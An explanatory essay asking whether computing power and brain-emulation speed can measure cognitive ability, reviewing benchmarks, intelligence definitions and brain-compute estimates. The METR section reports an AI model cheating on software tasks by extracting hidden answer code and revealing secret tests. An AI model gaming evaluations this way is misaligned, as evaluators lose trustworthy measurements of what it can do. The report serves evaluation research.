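# Can computing power and brain-emulation speed measure cognitive ability?

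## What hardware figures count and what a measure of ability must do

Computing power is the amount of calculation that a machine can do in a given time, or has done in total. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Forecasters of machine intelligence have long relied on such counts because there are records of hardware performance to plot, but no comparable records of intelligence. Some compare a computer's speed with an estimate of the brain's. Others extrapolate the computation used to train AI models, or calculate how fast an emulation (a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings) would run. All of these forecasts use a hardware figure to make a claim about cognitive ability, which is roughly how well a system learns, plans and solves problems, though formal definitions differ.

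Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines overtaking human minds, brought the step from computing power to cognitive ability into dispute. *Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 post for a reading group on the forum LessWrong, summarises his model, in which the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. This equation needs a unit of intelligence, and a commenter under the post pointed out that nobody had one. If one computer has twice the power of another, it might be twice as clever, because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or it might be cleverer by some fixed amount, because it forecasts the weather a fixed number of days further ahead.

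### Totals, rates and achieved speeds

FLOP stands for a total number of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s, which many people write as FLOPS, stands for the number per second. Multiplying the rate by the running time gives the total. A common estimate of the total for training a language model is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, that comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine sustaining 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take about 69 days to train it, and a machine a tenth as fast would produce the same model in nearly two years.

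Training compute is the total computation a developer uses to train a model, and it is used once. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer questions, and it adds up with each question. The two can vary separately because the same model can use a little computation on a question or a lot. The European Union's AI Act bases its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute alone.

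Every such count also depends on how precisely the machine stores its numbers. Scientific computing normally uses 64 bits per number (double precision, or FP64), whereas AI work often needs only 8 or even 4, and the same chip can do far more operations per second on shorter numbers. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives three headline speeds for Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory: 317 petaFLOP/s (317 × 10¹⁵) at 64 bits, 20 exaFLOP/s (20 × 10¹⁸) at 8 bits for training, and 40 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits for inference. The 4-bit speed is about 126 times the 64-bit speed on the same machine.

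Headline speeds are also upper limits. *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that Lux reached 220.79 petaFLOP/s on Linpack, the test that decides the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. That is about 70% of its stated 64-bit speed. Linpack favors high speeds because it uses a large block of equations that keeps the arithmetic units busy. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, has a theoretical peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s and reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on Linpack, according to *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (IT-Online, 2026). A companion test called HPCG fetches much more data from memory, and memory speed has grown more slowly than processor speed. *HPCG* (TOP500, 2026) ranks LineShine first on that test with 22 petaFLOP/s, which is 1% of its Linpack speed.

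Which machine is faster also depends on the test. Japan's Fugaku has less than half the Linpack speed of Aurora, an American machine, but nearly three times its HPCG speed. LineShine beats the American El Capitan on Linpack, but on a test that mixes high- and low-precision arithmetic, TOP500 lists LineShine fourth at 7.92 exaFLOP/s, while ScienceBlog's *El Capitan supercomputer dominates three global rankings* gives El Capitan 16.7.

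### Two things called the upload rate

In discussions of brain emulation, "upload rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean how fast a laboratory scans a brain into data, for example in cubic millimetres of tissue per day, or how fast the resulting emulation runs. Running speed is usually given as a speed-up factor, which is simulated brain time divided by real time. A factor below 1 means the emulation runs slower than a living brain.

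Bostrom treated scanning a brain separately from running its emulation. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6*, scanning and image interpretation tie up a lot of physical capital but matter less once human-level emulations exist. A project could expand its hardware for running uploads by orders of magnitude simply by buying more. A faster scanner shortens the wait for the first emulation but doesn't make it think faster. A brain that took ten years to scan might still run at a hundred times the speed of a living one.

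An emulation's speed relative to life is the FLOP/s that the computer achieves on this kind of work, divided by the FLOP needed to simulate one second of brain activity. If one second took 10¹⁸ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, then at its Linpack speed LineShine would run the emulation 2.2 times as fast as life. At its HPCG speed the ratio would be 0.022, or about 45 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity. Which speed applies would depend on how much data the emulation has to move, which the headline figure does not show.

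### Necessary, predictive, or a measure

People who cite hardware figures in an argument about ability may be claiming that the hardware is necessary for the ability, that it predicts the ability, or that it measures the ability. These claims need quite different evidence, and people can easily shift from one to another during an argument.

Necessity is the hardest to establish. To show that some ability requires at least a given amount of computation, one has to rule out every cheaper program, including the ones nobody has written yet. Mathematicians have proofs of this kind for a few narrow tasks, such as sorting a list by comparing its items in pairs. Nobody has one for playing chess as well as a world champion. A proposed threshold, on the other hand, falls as soon as one program succeeds below it. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, examined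 200 million positions per second. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite a later finding that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue's hardware was therefore sufficient, given its program, and not necessary. (Finding the better program took decades of further work, probably with a lot of computation in it, so the cheap route may not have been open at the time.)

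A weaker claim, that a given program does better with more computation, is much easier to test. You keep the program fixed and vary the amount of computation. Thompson and colleagues describe how the US weather agency, NOAA, does this. Its staff give two hours to a forecast that must normally finish in one, and check whether it improves. This gives good causal evidence, but only for that program and over that range of computation.

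Showing that a measure predicts ability requires data on many systems and, ideally, accurate predictions for systems outside the sample. While planning their machine, the Deep Blue team expected a gain of about 200 points of Elo (the chess rating scale) for every tenfold increase in speed. Thompson and colleagues later analyzed the history of computer chess and found a gain of 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in playing strength. Across the five fields they studied, which also included Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, the share ranged from 49% to 94%.

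I would not attribute those shares to hardware alone. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, notes in a blog post that chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Because the two grew together, comparing ratings with computing capacity alone also credits it with the effect of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

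Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the difference in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic questions, came from training compute, release date, the developer and the individual model. Training compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to it, but that figure comes from breaking down the scores of the best models alone. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the earliest and latest of those models, so it was likely to outweigh the other factors.

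The claim that hardware figures measure ability is stronger than either, because it requires equal figures to mean equal ability, whoever built the system and however it works. The same data are strong evidence against that. Among models from the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned its compute into test performance 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release period.

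### What a measure has to do

A proxy is a quantity that tends to vary with the thing of interest but is distinct from it. A household's electricity use is a fair proxy for the number of people living there, but insulating the loft can lower it without anyone moving out. To serve as a measure of ability, a hardware figure would have to rank systems in the right order, and differences in the figure would have to correspond to meaningful differences in ability. It would also have to keep tracking ability when other factors, such as efficiency, change.

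Training compute is an unreliable way to rank models by ability when they used similar amounts. A model trained with a thousand times more compute than another is very likely to be more capable, but with only a fivefold difference, a 41-fold spread in efficiency means either could be.

A scale that only ranks things gives no meaning to "twice as much", because any stretching of it that keeps the order is equally valid. Elo does more than rank players, since a difference of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64% for the stronger player anywhere on the scale. But Elo has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change none of its predictions, so a rating "12% higher" means nothing. Even careful work can overlook this. Thompson and colleagues fitted their chess data in two ways, once with a fixed number of points per tenfold increase in computing and once with a fixed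 percentage. The percentage version implies about 12% more Elo for each tenfold increase, a figure that would change if chess federations had chosen a different zero point.

The 2026 LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* grants that any order-preserving scale of intelligence is formally valid, then argues for one on which every tenfold increase in training compute (adjusted for better methods) counts as an equal step. Its main argument is that AI success rates on a test, plotted on this scale, follow a symmetrical S-curve much like those psychologists use for single questions in an IQ test. Based on that similarity, the post offers a guess of 50 IQ points per tenfold increase, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. A commenter replied that the curves would look about the same at any speed of progress, because test designers choose the difficulty so that a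 test lasts a while and don't bother releasing tests that models already pass. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes. The S-curves make the logarithmic scale convenient, but they don't establish that each step is an equal increase in ability. The post also gives a different rate for inference compute, around 100 points per tenfold increase, so the number of IQ points a FLOP adds would depend on whether it was used in training or inference.

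Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the training compute that major developers needed for one fixed, modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Researchers correct for such changes with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better methods, so that models with equal effective compute should perform equally well. In this study, progress shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. The correction is useful, but researchers calculate the factor from test scores. Effective compute is therefore partly a test result expressed in hardware units, and it can't serve as independent evidence of what the test measures.

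### Twice the square roots

Suppose the faster of the commenter's two computers does twice as many operations per second, and both run the same programs for an hour. The faster one computes twice as many square roots, because each takes about the same number of operations and none depends on the others. Sorting can work similarly. In Chalmers' *Growth rates*, a university textbook chapter, a machine ten times faster sorts 100,000 records in the time the old one took for 10,000, provided the work grows in proportion to the number of records.

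Often it grows faster than that. For example, a program that checks every possible selection from a list of n items has 2ⁿ selections to check, because each item is either in or out. One extra item doubles the work, so the faster machine can handle exactly one more item in its hour, whether the slower one managed 20 or 50. The table shows how much a faster machine increases the size of the largest problem that can be solved in an hour. The right-hand column comes from Garey and Johnson's classic 1979 textbook, as reproduced in Poole's *Understanding Time Complexity*, and the middle column applies the same arithmetic to a doubling of speed.

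| Work for a problem of size n | Machine twice as fast | Machine 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n | 2 times the size | 1,000 times the size |
| n² | 1.41 times | 31.6 times |
| n³ | 1.26 times | 10 times |
| 2ⁿ | 1 item more | 9.97 items more |
| 3ⁿ | 0.63 items more | 6.29 items more |

So both of the commenter's answers are correct, each for its own kind of task. The commenter's other example was a protein with a fixed number of extra residues, the links in its chain. That fits a program that tries every way the chain could fold, and a moderate-sized protein may have 10³⁰⁰ of them. But the successful programs don't search like that. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures, so the rule depends on the method as well as the task. In the records of Thompson and colleagues, which cover only five programs here, a doubling of computing power goes with about 2 more points out of 100 for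 accuracy. In weather forecasting, a doubling reduces the error by about a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit. How many days that adds to a forecast also depends on the observations, because looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements, as *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out.

In chess, the gain from doubling computing power is a fixed amount or a fixed ratio, depending on the scale. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, each doubling adds about 73 points at any level of play. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, those 73 points multiply the stronger player's odds by about 1.5, also at any level.

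## How cognitive ability itself is scored

A chess Elo rating measures only chess skill. Testing whether a hardware figure tracks general cognitive ability requires a score for that ability that doesn't come from the hardware. Researchers have proposed several. Some are mathematical definitions that nobody can compute exactly, and others are statistical summaries of AI models' test results.

### Universal intelligence

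Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through many psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever it has to deal with, such as a game or a puzzle, and after each action it returns a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. The formal version is a sum over environments:

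Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π stands for the agent, μ for an environment and Υ(π) for the agent's universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total never exceeds 1, so no single environment can dominate the sum. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

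The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will earn most of its reward in the environments with the largest weights. Deep Blue would score badly because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher.

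Υ can't be computed exactly because it depends on K. Establishing K would require ruling out every shorter program, but no general method can distinguish programs that run forever from those that are just slow. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable. Estimates can approach the true value, but there is no general way to know how close they are.

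Legg and Hutter deliberately left hardware out of the formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would consider it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. Speed is not in the formula either. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does not change until the agent acts, so the time an agent takes to choose an action does not affect its score. A brain emulation would score the same at a hundred times normal speed as at normal speed. Better hardware would raise the score only if the agent used it to choose better actions.

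The weighting is the most contested part. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights determine who scores higher, because skill in an environment that takes a long program to describe adds almost nothing to the score. Most workplaces are probably environments of this kind. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that people, whose brains specialize in handling human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Forecasting when machines will match people at their jobs therefore requires a different scale.

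### Skill and what it cost to acquire

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea of one absolute scale. A mathematical result known as the No Free Lunch theorem shows that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so any useful measure has to favor some problems over others. Legg and Hutter favor simple ones. Chollet favors the ones that matter to people, and he measures how efficiently a system learns to do them. Leaving out some averaging, his formula gives each task a contribution of

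value of the task × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system does on the task after training. Priors are how much of the solution the system contained before training, and experience is how much relevant new information it took in during training. Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution is missing from the simplest method that handles the training examples. If that method also works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score.

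Suppose two learners both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both begin with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs experience of 0.7, so it scores 0.5. A faster computer would let the second learner finish its practice sooner and then practice more, so it might well become more skilled than the first, but it would still need twice as much information, counting both priors and experience, to reach 0.8.

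Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores every situation it has met and copies the response to the nearest one. With enough data, such a table could play any video game well, and a computer can generate as much game data as its owner will pay for. His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a version of Dota 2 restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet concluded that the neural networks of the time were not much more than such tables. That was his interpretation of the evidence in 2019, and one can accept the definition without accepting that conclusion.

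More computation can also raise intelligence in Chollet's sense. His formula penalizes a system for the information it uses but not for its computation, and he mentions computing, time and energy only as factors that others might add. A system that used a huge amount of computation to learn more from the same few examples would therefore count as more intelligent. The effect of extra FLOP depends on whether they go into more practice or into better use of the same practice.

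Chollet built a test, ARC, on these principles (the later ARC-AGI tests descend from it). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so practicing on one should help little with the next. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a newer benchmark that tests whether models get better at a complex board game with experience, and reported that they struggle to. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

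Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. Language models trained on much of the internet rarely meet those conditions.

### The general factor in people and in models

Psychologists gave many people many tests and looked at how the scores varied together. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, g. Psychologists now commonly place g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as verbal or spatial reasoning below it and narrow skills below those.

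A factor of this kind describes how people differ, so it depends on who took the tests and which tests they took. Chollet compares it with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a set of athletic tests would produce a general factor too. The human body is useless in most of the universe, so that factor wouldn't show that the body is a general-purpose machine, only that every test was something human bodies can do.

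AI models show a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites Greg Burnham's analysis of benchmark scores, in which two underlying quantities account for most of the variation between models. One corresponds roughly to general capability. The other distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, and Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models often have that profile.

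A strong general factor in AI models' test scores is weaker evidence for a general ability than it looks, because the models span several years in which developers improved most skills at once by using more computation and better methods. A group of people that mixed six-year-olds with adults would also show a strong general factor, mostly because of age. Separating a general ability from this improvement over time would require comparing models of similar date and size.

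*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores machines out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the standard hierarchy of human abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. No healthy adult has a profile like that, so excellence at mathematics is a much weaker guide to a machine's other abilities than to a person's.

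The equal weights are hard to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points from the two categories, and doubts that a system that can't retain anything new should count as generally intelligent. The choice of average matters just as much. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one category makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together, so GPT-5 would score zero overall because it has a zero in at least one category.

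On the other hand, the categories come from a theory that predates the argument about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts their fixed structure as a strength of the definition, because a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient subset. Legg and Hutter had raised the more basic worry that a computer taking a human IQ test may be a collection of programs written to answer IQ questions, a possibility psychologists can ignore when they test people.

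### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't begin with a theory of mental abilities. It puts AI models and the benchmarks they take on one scale, using only the scores. The method resembles item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as a family of models linking people's responses on a test to a trait that nobody can observe directly. Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the index, use this equation:

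score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

An invented example has two models and two tests, with α equal to 1 on both tests. Model A scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. On the S-curve, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above a test's difficulty and 27% when it is one unit below, so the hard test must be two units harder. If the easy test has difficulty 0, the hard test has difficulty 2 and model A has capability 1. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 3, and the equation predicts it would score 95% on the easy test.

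| | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Model B (capability 3) | 95%, predicted | 73% |

The same two-unit gap between the models produces a difference of 46 percentage points on the hard test but only 22 on the easy one. Real scores also vary with the difficulty of the test. In data accompanying Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one version of GPT-5 mini, with an index value of 142, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

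In real data, α differs between benchmarks, and nobody knows any of the values beforehand. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted all the scores. Because neither training compute nor release date entered the calculation, the index is a fairer test of hardware figures than effective compute is.

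### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, uses the same S-curve but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take skilled humans from a few minutes to a day. It records how often the model succeeds and fits a curve for the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

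For example, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours might complete 35% of eight-hour tasks, 65% of two-hour tasks and 77% of one-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be a fifth of its 50% horizon. Task lengths are measured by how long a human takes. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that a time horizon is not how long the model runs. Running the same model on chips twice as fast would produce answers sooner but would not change the horizon.

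Even ordinary measurements are imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. In June 2026, METR had a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using its standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

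| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is the easiest to dismiss, because METR measures a task's difficulty by the time people need to do the work, and a model that finds the answer key has not done that work. The usual rule may be too harsh, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the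 best existing models.

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Ho and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every five months, so the choice of scoring rule can shift the figure by the equivalent of nearly two years of progress.

### Order, equal steps and stability

A hardware figure should be tested in the same way as these scales, starting with whether it ranks systems correctly. Universal intelligence gives every agent a number, but Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language shifts every complexity value K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a shift of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

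Epoch's index ranks models well overall. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its single capability number accounts for 81% of the variation. But it fails where developers specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat the index's predictions on a coding benchmark and often fell short on a visual one, where Gemini models did better than predicted, so which model is "more capable" depends on the job. METR's ranking depends on the scoring rule. Transformer notes that a score of 11.3 hours under one rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours under another would put it far ahead of Opus.

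It is harder to show that equal steps on a scale represent equal gains in capability. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine those intervals, and algebra supports the objection. If we replace each capability C in the worked example with e^C, do the same with the difficulties, and rewrite the equation to match, every predicted score stays the same. But model B's capability, which was two units above model A's, is now 7.4 times model A's, and no test result could show which scale is right.

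Epoch's index and METR's time horizon differ in this way. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon across the models they compared. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. Steady progress on Epoch's index therefore corresponds to exponential progress on METR's measure, so whether AI appears to be speeding up depends on which one is charted. Unlike Epoch's unit, METR's has a real zero and a plain meaning, since a ten-hour task takes a person twice as long as a five-hour one. But the longer task may not take twice the ability, because some tasks are long only because they are tedious.

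The index has an arbitrary zero, as Elo does, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a 15% difference, but on the paper's original scale the difference is 35% or 46%, depending on the version of Claude.

A model's score on the index can change even when the model hasn't, because Epoch recalculates everything as new scores arrive. Ho and colleagues also concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. The estimates are less precise near the top of a test. With α at 1, a rise from 50% to 52% moves the capability estimate by 0.08 units, but a rise from 95% to 97% moves it by about 0.5, so small errors in a nearly perfect score cause large errors in the estimate. In a toy version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an uncertainty of 4 points for a hypothetical model scoring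 95% on one benchmark, compared with 0.75 for a score in a more sensitive range. New, harder tests restore precision until models score near the top of those too.

Training compute is more stable than any of these measures and has better units. A model's training compute stays the same when new tests come out, and twice as many FLOP is twice as much computation. But compute is worse for ranking models by ability, because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency among developers. For systems far apart in ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index and the AGI score give the same order. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. A different mix of benchmarks could reverse the order of models that close together.

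## Estimating the human brain in operations per second

A brain can't run a benchmark such as Linpack, so researchers have to infer its speed in FLOP/s from other evidence, such as a program that does the work of one small part of the brain, a count of nerve connections, or the energy the brain uses. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, found published estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, a factor of 10¹⁶.

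### Moravec's retina

One of the best-known estimates starts from the eye. The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eyeball, sends signals to the brain along a million fibers. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treated each fiber as reporting an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Hans Moravec was a roboticist, and he knew that vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take

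1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Instructions and floating-point operations are different units, and the exchange rate between them varies from machine to machine.

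The scaling factor is easy to dispute. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³, a tenth of his later figure. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* also counts neurons, estimates the brain at 100 to 10,000 times the retina, and arrives at 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It is the computing power needed to perform the brain's functions, and emulating the brain would need more.

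Moravec checked his estimate against chess. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a far smaller fraction would have fitted the result equally well. A 1994 personal computer running a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov. If that computer ran at about 30 MIPS, Moravec's figure for the machines available to AI programs that year, Kasparov's efficiency was about one in three million.

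Moravec inferred a timetable from his estimate. He wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that intelligent machines are "paced by the growth of computing power". His evidence was that computers had gained abilities as they got faster. At 1 MIPS a vision program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS it could track complex gray patches, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He blamed the slow progress of AI between 1960 and 1990 on researchers' computers, which got cheaper but stayed at about 1 MIPS. This is reasonable evidence that hardware was limiting AI at the time, although some of the gains came from better vision programs.

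Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. That part of the forecast held up well, since by 2020 a graphics processor costing about $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But in *Rise of the Robots*, he allowed until 2050 for robots with that much computing power to start rivaling people.

### Kurzweil's sums

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain, which he considered enough to reproduce what each region does. He estimated that reproducing every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second and 10³ calculations per signal.

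Using the lower figure, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023. He put the capability of the human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second, counting ten billion brains, and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much around 2049. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he arrived at 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when he expected machine intelligence to transform human life. In that reconstruction, industry would be adding at least as much computing power each year in the early 2030s as all living human brains contain, and by the mid-2040s a single $1,000 machine would match those brains combined.

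Kurzweil concluded that nonbiological intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before 2050. This treats calculations per second as a measure of intelligence, but a billionfold increase in computing power wouldn't justify calling a player "a billion times better at chess". At the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in the chess data, it would add about 2,200 points, if the trend held that far. The player would have an enormous advantage, with the odds of winning multiplied by about 280,000.

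The timetable also depends less on the brain estimate than it appears to. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of his earlier figure, but his dates hardly change. If computing power doubles every year, as he claimed in 2005, a hundredfold cut should make the hardware available almost seven years earlier. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he acknowledges that people argue more about whether the software will exist than about the hardware.

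### Carlsmith's estimate of what would be enough

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a bridge by studying the only one in existence. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough to build a bridge, but someone may know how to build one with half as many.

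Carlsmith put the most weight on modelling the brain's mechanism. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which cross to the next neuron at connections called synapses. A model that receives and sends the same signals as a neuron could do that neuron's work even if it left out most of what happens inside the cell. He therefore estimated how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and how much arithmetic it takes to model each arrival.

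| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving at synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One FLOP per arriving spike covers a simple model in which the spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's activity. The factor of 100 leaves room for complications. A total in this range also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for computing when each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons fires. The upper end is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe in detail the electrical currents behind a spike, though Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary.

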